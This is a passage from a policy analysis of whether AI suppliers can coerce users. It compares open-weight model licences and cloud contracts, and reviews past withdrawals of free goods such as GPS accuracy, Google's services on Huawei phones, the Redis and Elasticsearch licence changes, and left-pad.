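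*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". Moonshot AI gives its weights to everyone and cannot take them back, so once the ministry has downloaded a copy, Moonshot has no position between the ministry and that copy. It therefore seems odd to say that Moonshot, or Beijing, has power over people because they accepted free weights.

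Farrell and Newman also exclude some kinds of trade from their theory. They argue that the oil market is too diversified for anyone to control a point everyone must pass through, and that the theory does not fit commodities that many suppliers sell without network infrastructure. Weights that thousands of people can copy for one another look rather like such a commodity. Strong encryption is a precedent. The United States restricted its export in the 1990s, but, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely given up on the restrictions by 2000.

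This objection succeeds for the copy a user already has. But users of a free model usually also build products around it, train staff to use it and wait for the next release, and the maker might gain influence through any of these.

The first possible source of control is technical standards. If most tools suited Kimi best and most programmers learned on it, users would find it hard to switch, through the same kind of network effect that built SWIFT. So far this effect looks weak. The program vLLM runs models from many developers, and Amazon's cloud offers several Chinese model families. The maker of a downloaded model also misses some of the benefits of being a hub. Google improves its services by studying what its users do, but Moonshot, Kimi's developer, learns nothing from what a ministry does with a private copy.

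Habits may matter more. Officials who consult a Chinese model every day might gradually adopt the view of Taiwan presented in its answers. Beijing might value that influence highly, but it would not be a bargaining advantage in Drezner's sense, because Beijing couldn't threaten to switch off the local copy unless the ministry's government made a concession.

Makers get the most leverage from expected updates. The objection partly fails here, because users who count on new releases have something to lose. But a threat to withhold updates is hard to direct at one country. A supplier state that closes one ministry's account hurts that ministry and loses one customer, while one that stops a developer from publishing hurts users in every country, including friendly ones. A developer also cannot easily exclude one country from a release, because people elsewhere can download the files and pass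 them on.

A developer can choose a model's customers only before it releases the weights. Moonshot could do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days, which is too short to matter much. But if developers began to wait a year, users could only rent each new model during its most valuable year, and the supplier state would have the usual power of a supplier over renters.

The reply to the objection is therefore moderately strong for the next version of a model but doesn't apply to the copy already in use. It establishes ordinary dependence on a supplier, which seldom works as a weapon against one chosen country. Chip suppliers keep their power despite the objection, because nobody gives chips away and a seller can refuse a particular buyer.

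### What the cases should show

If this application of the theory to AI is right, the record of past cut-offs and of countries' choices should fit six predictions.

1. A supplier state can cut off renters within days but cannot disable a copy on a user's own machines. One clear case of a government switching off such a copy from abroad would refute this.

2. When a supplier withdraws something free, users suffer at once if they need constant contact with the supplier, as they do for a GPS signal. They suffer more slowly if they hold a complete copy, as Huawei did of Android's open-source code.

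3. Pressure through open weights falls on future releases and hits users in many countries together. A developer that kept new weights from one country for a long time, while publishing them everywhere else, would show that the threat is easier to aim than it seems.

4. Governments that want power over users of open weights turn to chips and cloud services, because they cannot recall the files.

5. After a cut-off, many more users add an open-weight fallback than replace their American chips. If most of them simply return to the restored service and prepare nothing, coercion drives users away more slowly than Farrell and Newman expect.

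6. Governments read traffic at hubs more often than they close them, since secret collection gives users no reason to leave. Public cases are a poor test of this prediction, because successful collection tends to stay secret.

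## Legal texts: what licences and contracts promise

A supplier that rents out a model may have promised not to close a customer's account, but the contracts leave suppliers wide freedom to stop the service, and almost complete freedom when a government orders them to. People who favour renting because a contract binds the supplier therefore overestimate that protection, though they are right that a developer that gives a model away owes its users nothing. The developer may still have the right to forbid the use of a downloaded copy that it cannot reach.

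### What free licences allow

A licence is an owner's permission to do what copyright or patent law would otherwise let the owner forbid. The *Apache 2.0 License*, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for software in 2004, offers a cautious user the most security. Everyone who contributed to the work grants a copyright licence and a patent licence, both perpetual and irrevocable. The one exception is that a user that sues someone for patent infringement over the licensed work loses its own patent licence for that work. A ministry is unlikely to bring such a suit, and it would keep its copyright licence if it did.

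The MIT licence is much shorter. It lets anyone who obtains a copy of the software use, change, share and sell it, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. It does not contain the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable". Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for the earlier model Kimi K2, kept this basic wording.

Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, compares the licence terms of several developers. Of the Chinese models released in July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models used Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's GLM models used MIT. DeepSeek had chosen MIT for R1 that January. Moonshot's terms have become stricter over time. For Kimi K2, it asked only that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

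Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence keeps that condition and adds one for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

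Neither condition applies to internal use, meaning use that gives third parties no access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. A ministry that uses K3 to summarise its own reports is clearly exempt. If it used K3 to answer citizens' questions, it would lose the exemption, but it would need an agreement only if it sold access to models or ran a very large commercial product.

A national AI cloud is in a worse position. If a state-owned telecoms company offered K3 to the country's hospitals and businesses, it would probably count as selling access to a model, and all its revenue, including from phone contracts, would count towards the $20 million. The country would still need a signed agreement with a Chinese company, even though it owned the machines and held the weights.

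The K3 licence has no limits by country and no termination clause, but it requires users to comply with "applicable laws and regulations" without specifying whose. If Beijing restricted foreign use of K3, Moonshot might argue that a foreign ministry had broken this condition. A court in the ministry's country would probably ask why Chinese law should apply to a computer there. Other vague wording could affect ordinary users sooner. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether Kimi K2 "is used for" a product if a company only cleans data with it and trains its own model on the data. Moonshot kept the phrase in the K3 licence.

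Some Western developers impose conditions that exclude more users. Willison reports that the French company Mistral grants no rights in its Devstral 2 model to companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. A large European bank would therefore need a separate deal to use it. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, withholds its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. The accompanying policy forbids military use, so an army without special permission would have no right to run Llama 4, even though its copy would still work. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

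### Can a developer take a free licence back?

Apache 2.0 rules this out in its text. The MIT and Kimi K3 licences leave it to general law, on which lawyers disagree.

The argument that free licences can be revoked starts with everyday permissions. Someone who lets a neighbour cross a field for free can usually withdraw permission, because the neighbour gave nothing in return. American law has traditionally treated free copyright licences in much the same way. But if the user has paid or given something else of value, the licence is part of a contract and the owner can't simply cancel it.

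Opponents reply that developers of free software get something in return. The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which an American federal appeals court decided in 2008. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that published free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without giving the credit the licence required. The trial court thought Katzer had at most broken a promise. That left Jacobsen with little, because the usual remedy for a broken promise is money and the software had no price. The appeals court held that giving credit was a condition of the permission, so copying without credit could infringe copyright and a judge could order Katzer to stop. It also recognised that authors benefit economically from free licences, for example through a better reputation and others' improvements.

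The judgment's main ruling helps developers enforce conditions like those attached to Kimi K3, but its remarks about economic benefits help users by supporting the view that a free licence rests on an exchange. The court did not decide whether Jacobsen could have withdrawn permission from someone who followed the terms. A user that had spent money building on a free model would have a further defence against revocation, because courts can stop an owner from going back on a promise that others have reasonably relied on. A developer would therefore probably struggle to revoke a licence from a user that had obeyed it, though the law is not settled.

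Copyright may not cover model weights, because a training program rather than a person produces the numbers. If it doesn't, revoking the licence may withdraw a permission the user never needed.

Suppose Moonshot, on Beijing's orders, announced that nobody outside China could use K3 any longer. The ministry's copy would keep working. To stop the ministry, Moonshot would have to discover the use and then normally sue in the ministry's country, because copyright law differs by country. It would be asking judges to enforce a Chinese foreign-policy measure against their own government. That country's parliament could also change the law. In the United States, copyright owners already cannot make the federal government stop using their work without permission and can only claim compensation.

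Companies face more risk. If a carmaker has factories in China, Moonshot could sue it in a Chinese court. Customers or insurers might also object to a disputed licence, wherever the carmaker operates. Large cloud hosts are the most exposed because they need Moonshot's agreement to sell K3. If Moonshot ended those agreements, users without suitable machines of their own could lose access to the model.

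A free licence does not entitle the user to the next version. Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3 without changing anyone's rights in K2, much as HashiCorp and Redis changed the licences of later versions of their software. Moonshot also disclaims all warranties and liability, so it does not owe users a fix for a security flaw.

### What suppliers promise paying customers

Paying customers get several promises that free licences lack. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company must keep a customer's data confidential, may not train models on it and must defend the customer against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. OpenAI's standard terms of May 2025 guarantee that the service will broadly match its documentation.

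The promises to keep supplying the service are weaker. Anthropic may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from supplying the customer. It may also suspend the service if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to run the service. A ministry could lose access to its model because of a dispute between Anthropic and a cloud company, and Anthropic would owe the ministry nothing for the suspension.

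Google Cloud's terms (2025) appear more generous, because Google promises twelve months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement. But Google may also end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so the longer period doesn't help a customer that Google wants to drop. Nor does it prevent changes that the law requires or that would spare Google a substantial economic burden.

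OpenAI's 2025 terms run for a fixed period, and OpenAI may end them early mainly for a serious breach or insolvency. During that period, it may suspend the service if the law requires it, if the customer violates OpenAI's policies or in a security emergency. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026 and summarises it as having much the same three grounds for suspension.

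A contract for a service does not guarantee a particular model either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that requests to the model would fail from 22 January 2027. It also gives tentative earliest retirement dates for newer models. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, that date is in June 2027.

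A year is plenty for an office that can switch models in a week. But if an army needed eleven months to clear a new model for use, and began on the day Fable 5 was released, it could count on only about one month of use. An open-weight model on the army's own machines would stay the same for as long as the army wanted, which may matter as much as protection against a hostile government.

Suppliers also choose which countries to serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban on customers from places such as China to organisations controlled by companies based there, wherever those organisations operate. Control includes direct or indirect ownership of more than 50%. A software company in Singapore could lose access to Claude after a Chinese company bought 51% of it, even without a government order.

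European customers sign with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, and take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. This is convenient in a dispute over money but offers little protection against an order from American authorities, because the company that develops and controls the models is American. Google's standard terms, by contrast, would require a foreign ministry to sue in Santa Clara County, California.

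American federal agencies have negotiated better terms. Anthropic must keep serving them while a contract dispute is pending. If it removes a country from its supported list, an agency using Claude there can keep using it for six months, unless the law prohibits this. OpenAI needs an agency's consent before it materially reduces the service, and must refund the unused part of the fee if it discontinues the service. A large ministry in another country could ask for similar terms. But even the American agencies accept that suppliers must obey the law, and OpenAI's federal terms list "governmental action" among the events that excuse a failure to perform.

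Buying through an intermediary can add another way to lose access. Federal agencies buy Claude through a reseller, and Anthropic may suspend an agency's access if the reseller fails to pay.

Hosts can add restrictions to open-weight models too. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers of its hosted Kimi models from using the outputs to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence contains no such restriction, so a user that downloads the weights avoids the one Databricks imposes.

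### What a customer could recover

Suppose a ministry pays $1.2 million in advance for a year of access to a closed model. After four months, the supplier's government orders the access cut off. The ministry loses work worth $2 million while it has no model, and it spends $500,000 on a replacement.

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the ministry could not recover the $2.5 million, because Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. The standard terms of all three companies give it little claim to the $800,000 it paid for the remaining eight months. OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable, Google need not refund fees when a contract ends, and Anthropic's main terms contain no promise of a refund in this situation. National law might still require a refund, since some legal systems make a supplier return money for a service it can no longer lawfully provide.

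Under OpenAI's federal terms, the ministry could ask for the $800,000 back, but it would have to show that OpenAI had discontinued the service. OpenAI might dispute that if it had only suspended the service. Even if the ministry won, it would recover only the $800,000.

If the supplier had cut off the ministry without notice for its own reasons, the ministry could claim for breach of contract. But all three companies generally limit such claims to the previous twelve months' fees, which here were $1.2 million. Anthropic also excludes the cost of finding a substitute. OpenAI and Google exclude indirect losses without mentioning substitutes, so a customer could argue that the $500,000 was a direct loss.

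Customers could also misread the term "service credit", which in many cloud contracts means a discount after an outage. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) use it for balances that customers buy in advance or receive in promotions.

Notice is often worth more than compensation. User A, in the earlier example, lost 300 during its three-month search for another model. Before switching, it would have lost 200 with one month's notice and nothing with three months' notice. But an order from the supplier's government can override the notice period, so customers can't rely on notice in the kind of crisis that worries an army.

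The main terms compare as follows.

| Terms | Who may end the user's rights | Notice | User's remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Apache 2.0 License* | Nobody, except that a user who brings a patent suit loses its patent licence | None | None | The copy and the right to use it |
| MIT and Kimi K3 | Unclear, as neither has a termination clause | None | None, but the user could defend itself in court | The copy, and probably the right to use it |
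| Meta's Llama 4 | Meta, if the user breaks the terms | None specified | None | Nothing lawful, as the user must delete the copy |
| Anthropic, standard | Either side, for any reason | 30 days from Anthropic, or none if the law prohibits supply | Up to 12 months' fees for a breach, nothing for a suspension | Answers the customer has saved |
| OpenAI, standard (2025) | Either side, for a serious breach or insolvency; OpenAI may suspend if the law requires | 30 days to correct a breach, possibly none before a suspension | Usually up to 12 months' payments for a breach | Answers the customer has saved |
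| Google Cloud, standard | Either side, for any reason | 30 days from Google, or none if the law prohibits supply | Usually up to 12 months' fees for a breach | Answers the customer has saved |

Most of these free licences leave the user with more than the contracts do, although they contain fewer promises. A contract for access obliges the supplier to provide the service every day, and a government can forbid it to continue. With open weights, the user already has everything the developer is going to deliver. But a contract gives better protection against misconduct by the supplier, such as careless handling of secrets, and it gives the user someone to call when the model fails.

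Neither a licence nor a contract guarantees access to the next version of a model. An ordinary contract doesn't oblige a supplier to sell each new model to every customer, and OpenAI warns even federal agencies that new features may reach them late because of security requirements.

### Contracts that leave the customer with a copy

A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a closed model's weights to be put in escrow, where an independent agent would hold them and release them to the customer if events listed in the contract occurred. Software customers have long used escrow for source code, usually in case the supplier goes bankrupt. To protect a ministry from a political cut-off, the contract would have to list a government order as one of the events.

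The location of the weights would then be crucial, because the American government could forbid their release if the agent kept them in California. The agent would need to hold the weights in the ministry's country before any crisis, together with the decryption key and the software that runs the model. The supplier might need an export licence to send them there, and it would worry about theft. The ministry would also need suitable chips and would need to test occasionally that the stored model worked.

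Anthropic's standard terms offer no escrow. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. That may allow it to bring back old models, but it gives customers no right to run them. The promise also lapses if the company fails, which is when customers usually need escrow.

A customer can also install the closed model on its own premises. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025, including on machines with no internet connection. Such a machine could keep running after a cut-off if it didn't need regular permission from the supplier. A buyer should check whether the software contains an expiry date and who can renew it. After a government order, the customer might lose the legal right to use the model, as with a revoked free licence, and would probably lose updates and repairs.

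No supplier can promise that its government won't issue an order, so the two governments would have to address that risk themselves. They could agree to exempt certain ministries from future restrictions, or to allow six months for an orderly switch. A later government might break the agreement, and the user state would probably have no court that could enforce it quickly. It would be safer to get approval in advance for the weights to stay and run in the user's country during a dispute, because the ministry would still have the model if the supplier state broke its word.

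## Free goods that were withdrawn

Governments and companies were withdrawing free goods long before anyone published the weights of an AI model. What users lost depended mainly on whether they had their own copy. Someone who has downloaded a program can run it without its maker, as can a ministry that keeps model weights on its own machines. But a satellite signal, an app store or a free chatbot works only while someone else keeps it running. Past withdrawals mostly stopped a service or the next version and left existing copies working, though the Chinese phone maker Huawei also lost access to chips.

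### A signal from American satellites

The American military owns the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which broadcast signals that receivers use to calculate their position. Anyone may use the civilian signal for free. From 25 March 1990 the United States deliberately made that signal less accurate, through a feature called Selective Availability. The American government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points* put the horizontal error at about 100 metres. The error followed a code, so authorised users, chiefly the American and allied armed forces, could remove it. Civilian ships could still find a harbour with the degraded signal, but it might show a driver on the wrong street.

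The government also set the error to zero in September 1990 for the war against Iraq, in which many American soldiers carried civilian receivers, and restored it on 1 July 1991. Civilian users around the world gained an accurate signal and then lost it for reasons unrelated to them.

In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, and promised civilians positions up to ten times more accurate. He added that the United States had shown it could "selectively deny GPS signals on a regional basis" when its security was at risk. The government was giving up a restriction that hurt all civilian users, including American businesses, but keeping the ability to deny signals in a chosen region. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without Selective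 Availability, which, according to the official page *Selective Availability*, would make the 2000 decision permanent. Regional denial probably remains possible, because an army can jam the signal locally.

According to many Indian accounts, Washington had already used such a power against India during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when it refused India's request for GPS data on the mountains where the two armies were fighting. The usual story is doubtful, because Indian receivers got the civilian signal with the same error as receivers elsewhere, and no known American document records a regional shutdown. Washington may instead have refused access to the more precise military signal. The story still helped to justify India's own regional navigation system, whose seventh satellite was launched in 2016.

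Other powers built alternatives too. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They write that even America's allies paid for a duplicate because no assurance from Washington was fully credible. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since European governments also wanted work for their space industry. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than sixteen years after Clinton's announcement, and China completed BeiDou's global network in 2020.

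Most new phones use several satellite navigation systems at once, so if GPS were withdrawn, their owners would lose some accuracy but rarely the whole service. GPS also never exposed them to the panopticon effect, because a receiver sends nothing back and the satellites' operator cannot tell who is using the signal. The provider of a free chatbot can both monitor its users and block them.

The American practice of the 1990s suggests another risk for anyone who rents a model. A supplier could give some foreign customers a slightly worse model without closing their accounts, and those customers would find this much harder to detect than a loss of access.

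### Huawei and the two parts of Android

Any phone maker may use the open code in Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. Google offers its own Android apps and services, such as Maps and the Play Store, only on phones it has certified.

On 16 May 2019 the American government put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without a licence. As Fortune (2019) explained, Huawei could keep using Android because the code was open. It would still get security fixes through the open-source project, but more slowly.

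Huawei phones on sale by 16 May 2019 kept Google's apps and updates for as long as American law allowed, but later phones got neither, according to a statement by Google's lawyer Tristan Ostrowski that CnTechPost (2020) reprinted. Google also warned owners against installing its apps themselves, because the apps would not work reliably on uncertified phones.

Huawei therefore had all the open code but could not supply what many foreign customers wanted from an Android phone. The change mattered far less in China, because phones there already lacked Google's services. Comparing China with other regions gives a rough idea of how losing Google affected Huawei. The figures below come from Huawei's annual report for 2019, Capacity Media's *US embargo crashes Huawei’s sales everywhere but China* for 2020 and Converge Digest for 2021.

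| Change in Huawei's revenue | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +36.2% | +15.4% | −31% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | +0.7% | −12.2% | −27% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | −13.9% | −8.7% | −16.7% |
| Americas | +9.6% | −24.5% | −26.3% |

Huawei attributed the fall in Asia-Pacific in 2019 partly to the loss of Google's services and partly to the investment cycles of phone networks. Eric Xu, its chairman at the time, said American sanctions had cost the consumer business $10 billion overseas that year (TechNode, 2020). The consumer business still grew by 34% overall, thanks to sales in China.

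The comparison is imperfect because the figures include network equipment as well as phones, and patriotic buying may have raised sales in China. From 2020 Washington also restricted Huawei's supply of chips. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2021), thought the restrictions then in force could cost the smartphone business about $30 billion in 2021. Revenue in China fell by 31% that year, and the loss of Google is very unlikely to have been the reason. The chip restrictions were not the only cause, because Chinese networks had finished much of their 5G construction and Huawei had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Even so, the timing suggests that losing Google's services hurt Huawei abroad within months, and that losing chips hurt it later, both in China and abroad.

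Replacing Android took much longer. Huawei's own system, HarmonyOS, relied heavily on Android at first, according to mobiFlip's *Huawei feiert großen Software-Meilenstein* (2026). Huawei did not launch a version free of both Android's open-source code and the Linux kernel beneath it until October 2024, more than five years after the cut-off, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). That version and its successor ran on 36 million devices at the end of 2025, according to TechNode (2026), and the total had passed 100 million by November 2026. Android's open-source code let Huawei keep selling working phones while it wrote a replacement.

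HarmonyOS has not won back Huawei's customers abroad. Huawei's store offers 460,000 apps, but mobiFlip counts only 17,000 outside China, and Instagram is not among them. Seven years after the cut-off, DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (2026) described global expansion as the next step. China provided about 70% of Huawei's revenue in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*, up from 59% in 2019.

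The full cost of the replacement is hard to estimate. In 2019 Huawei raised the budget of one programme for app developers to $1 billion. Its total research spending reached about $28 billion in 2025, though this also paid for chips, network equipment and cars.

Huawei had a complete copy of the open code but still suffered quickly, because foreign customers cared more about the services that ran on top of it. Its experience corrects a prediction drawn from Farrell and Newman's theory, that withdrawal harms users slowly if they hold a complete copy. A ministry could be exposed in the same way if it downloaded an open-weight model but relied on the developer's website for web search, document storage or a coding assistant. To find out how much of the product it holds, it could disconnect the machine from the internet for a day and see what its staff can no longer do.

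### Three companies that closed their code

Between 2021 and 2024, three American companies withdrew free software that others had copied in full. Elastic makes Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of text. HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up cloud servers from written instructions. Redis makes a database of the same name, which keeps data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. All three had given their code away and then objected when other businesses sold services based on it.

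Elastic changed its licence in January 2021, saying it was reacting to AWS, which sold a competing search service (Willison, 2024, *Elasticsearch is open source, again*). About a week later, AWS promised in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* to continue the last free version as a separate project, known as a fork. In April the fork became OpenSearch, with people from AWS, Red Hat, SAP, Capital One and Logz.io involved.

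Apache SkyWalking, a free tool for monitoring software, stored its data in Elasticsearch. That storage kept working after Elastic changed its licence, but the new terms were incompatible with SkyWalking's own licence, so the project could not move to newer versions of Elasticsearch. In May 2021, after about four months without an upgrade path, SkyWalking told users in *OpenSearch, a new storage option to avoid ElasticSearch's SSPL* that OpenSearch solved the problem.

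HashiCorp moved Terraform to a more restrictive licence in August 2023. Several companies whose products depended on Terraform started a fork, OpenTofu, and released a stable version in January 2024. Under HashiCorp's new licence, each version still becomes open source after four years.

Redis (2024) announced its licence change on 20 March 2024 and stated that it was "not retroactive". Users could keep the old versions indefinitely, and the company promised to keep fixing critical security flaws in them until a later release. Organisations could also use new versions internally for free. Companies that sold Redis to others as a service lost out, because they now needed an agreement. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 makes almost the same distinction between internal use and sale as a service.

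Eight days later the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced a fork called Valkey (Linux Foundation, 2024). AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed it. Several of its leaders knew the code well, including Madelyn Olson, an AWS engineer who had spent four years on Redis's core team. The first test version let people switch from Redis without rewriting their programs, according to the Linux Foundation's *Valkey Community Announces Release Candidate*. Huawei was among the companies that joined later.

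Large companies paid for most of this work, for commercial reasons. AWS and Google wanted to keep selling a popular database without paying Redis for it. The Stack noted the irony that critics had recently accused AWS of "strip mining" open source, meaning taking free code and giving little back. Users of the fork benefited anyway, and they only had to trust that the sponsors would stay interested.

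Elastic added an open-source licence again in August 2024, after three and a half years without one, and Redis did the same in May 2025, after just over a year. Both chose the AGPL, which obliges anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. HashiCorp, which IBM had bought by then, did not return to an open-source licence.

The forks alone don't explain why the companies reopened their code, because by then the companies had mostly got what they wanted. Elastic had expected a fork, and said of the whole policy that "while it was painful, it worked", because Amazon now sold its own product under its own name. Trollope (2025), writing as head of Redis in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, said the change had achieved its goal with AWS and Google but damaged relations with the wider community. The forks continued independently after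 the companies reopened their code.

### Accounts, maintainers and a missing package

Even when the code stays free, people can lose the place where they store it, their part in developing it, or the site they download it from.

GitHub is an American website, owned by Microsoft, where programmers store code and work on it together. In July 2019 it restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of American sanctions. They could still reach public projects but lost their private ones and all paid features. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the law did not let the company warn users in advance. Programmers usually keep a full copy of a project on their own computer, so many still had their code, but those whose latest private work was stored only on GitHub could no longer reach it. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained an American government licence to restore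 full service in Iran.

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the list of its maintainers. Maintainers review changes to their part of the code before it goes into the next version. Kroah-Hartman cited compliance requirements, and another developer later explained that the maintainers were removed because they worked for companies under American sanctions. The people removed could still download, change and run Linux, but they had lost their official say in the next version. Russian companies could develop their own version of Linux, but they would have to keep merging thousands of changes from the main project or gradually fall behind it. Users of a Chinese open-weight model have no such official say, because the developer alone decides how to train the next model.

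The shortest of these disruptions began in March 2016, when npm, which ran the main site for sharing JavaScript code, decided that the messaging company Kik should have the package name "kik". Azer Koçulu, the programmer who had been using the name, then deleted 273 packages from the site. One of them, left-pad, contained a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, many without knowing, because they used other packages that used it. Hundreds of requests a minute began to fail.

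Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but as version 1.0.0. Some popular tools required version 0.0.3, so they kept failing. npm restored the original from a backup two and a half hours after the trouble began and promised to make such deletions harder.

The projects that depended on left-pad failed because they downloaded it again for each build. Copies already on people's computers still worked. An AI system has the same weakness if it downloads its model from Hugging Face whenever a new server starts. A similar model might not be an adequate replacement, because the small add-ons that users train for one set of weights generally don't work with another. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3 to every server would also take much longer than copying a few lines of JavaScript. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully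 obtained and the means to run them, rather than count on continued access to a download site.

### What users kept

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Free good | Who withdrew it, and why | What users kept | What they lost | Time to a substitute | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate GPS signal | United States, for military reasons | Their receivers and a poorer signal | Accuracy, from 1990 to 2000 | Over 16 years from 2000 for Galileo, about 20 for BeiDou | European and Chinese governments |
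| Google's services on new Huawei phones | Google, on American orders | Android's open code, and services on older models | Apps, app store and certification | Over 5 years in China, still incomplete abroad | Huawei |
| Elasticsearch | Elastic, to stop AWS reselling it | Old versions | Open-source new versions | About 3 months | Mainly AWS |
| Terraform | HashiCorp, to stop rivals reselling it | Old versions | Open-source new versions, for 4 years each | About 5 months | Companies that built on it |
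| Redis | Redis, to make cloud companies pay | Old versions, and new ones for internal use | Freedom to resell new versions | Fork announced in 8 days | AWS, Google and others |
| Private projects on GitHub | GitHub, because of sanctions | Public code and local copies | Private projects and paid features | About 18 months in Iran, when service returned | The users |
| A role in maintaining Linux | Linux developers, because of sanctions | The code | Influence over the next version | None within the project | The people removed and their employers |
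| left-pad | Its author, in a dispute over a name | Copies already on their machines | New downloads | 2.5 hours | npm and volunteers |

Nobody switched off a copy in any of these cases. That agrees with the theory's first prediction, though only the orders against Huawei and the sanctions on GitHub's users came from a government that might have wanted to switch copies off. Users who lost a served good felt it immediately, and their wait for a substitute depended on how much someone had to build. Restoring a file took hours, writing an operating system and attracting app makers took years, and launching a set of satellites took more than a decade. People who held copied code lost only its later versions, and someone else usually began supplying those within months.

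Suppliers could also target users more precisely when they withdrew a served good. Google could refuse to certify one company's phones, and GitHub could restrict accounts in particular places. But no one could block Huawei from the open Android code while leaving it available to everyone else. The licence changes did single out cloud companies, but only because businesses that sell a product openly are easy to sue.

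These cases are not a fair sample, because they became famous when something dramatic happened. When a small company closes its code and nobody continues it, users move to something else and the case gets little attention. All three forks continued software that other large companies were making money from, so these cases probably make forks seem more likely than they are. The sample also leaves out free goods that nobody withdrew. Many thousands of open-source projects have kept their licences for decades, and GPS has stayed accurate for civilians since 2000. The cases are better evidence of how a withdrawal affects users than of how likely one is.

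### Could someone continue an abandoned model?

If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, others would find it much harder to take over Kimi than AWS and Google found it to take over Redis. Valkey's developers had everything that the makers of Redis had: the complete source code and several of the programmers who had maintained it. They could improve it one small change at a time, for the cost of their salaries.

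Twenty programmers would cost $6 million a year, assuming $300,000 each. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a trend under which a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That amount would pay the twenty programmers for over 160 years.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a group that took over Kimi K3 would start from its weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, but it had the original training data, the staff who had built the model and many chips. The group would start with none of these. To correct a mistake, it would have to train the model on better examples, since weights can't be edited like lines of code, and then check that the training had not made the model worse at something else.

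Code and weights also age for different reasons. A database from 2021 still stores data, but it becomes dangerous when attackers find flaws that nobody fixes, and awkward when newer programs no longer work with it. A fork can deal with both problems with fairly little effort. Weights need fewer repairs, since most security fixes go into the program that runs them, but an old model lacks information about recent events and falls behind newer models in ability. A ministry can supply much of the missing information by including recent documents in its requests, but closing the gap in ability is harder because it takes more training.

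The falling cost of training helps the group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. After three years, or four and a half halvings, matching today's models would take only about a twenty-third of the computing power. If the computing for a training run costs $500 million now, the computing for an equally capable model would cost about $22 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build "last year's model".

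A group working this way would trail the leaders but would not necessarily keep falling further behind. In the earlier example, User B's supplier stopped publishing new versions. If User B's disadvantage stopped growing, it lost less than half as much over three years as it did if the disadvantage kept growing, and it finished slightly ahead of the renter.

Someone would still have to pay for the training, and the cloud companies have less reason to than they had with Redis. A cloud company cannot simply offer a different database to customers who have built their programs around one. Customers who use Kimi can switch to another open-weight model with much less work, mostly testing, so a cloud company would probably point them to one. Amazon and Google also train their own models and would presumably rather promote those. The nearest thing to a fork for an AI user is therefore another developer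 that still publishes weights.

If every leading developer stopped publishing its models, governments might have to pay for one together, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling capacity within regions. Galileo would then be a closer precedent than Valkey. European governments spent billions on Galileo and waited more than sixteen years for it, but the task of telling people where they are hardly changed in that time. A jointly built AI model would have to compete with rivals that improved every few months.

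## Paid services that were cut off

A contract and a supplier's wish to keep its business do not always protect a paying customer from losing service. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed an American government order by switching off its two newest models for all customers within hours. Other suppliers have cut off paying customers, or prepared to, because of sanctions or their own security policies. In each case, customers stood to lose a service they were already using, but their chips were not at risk.

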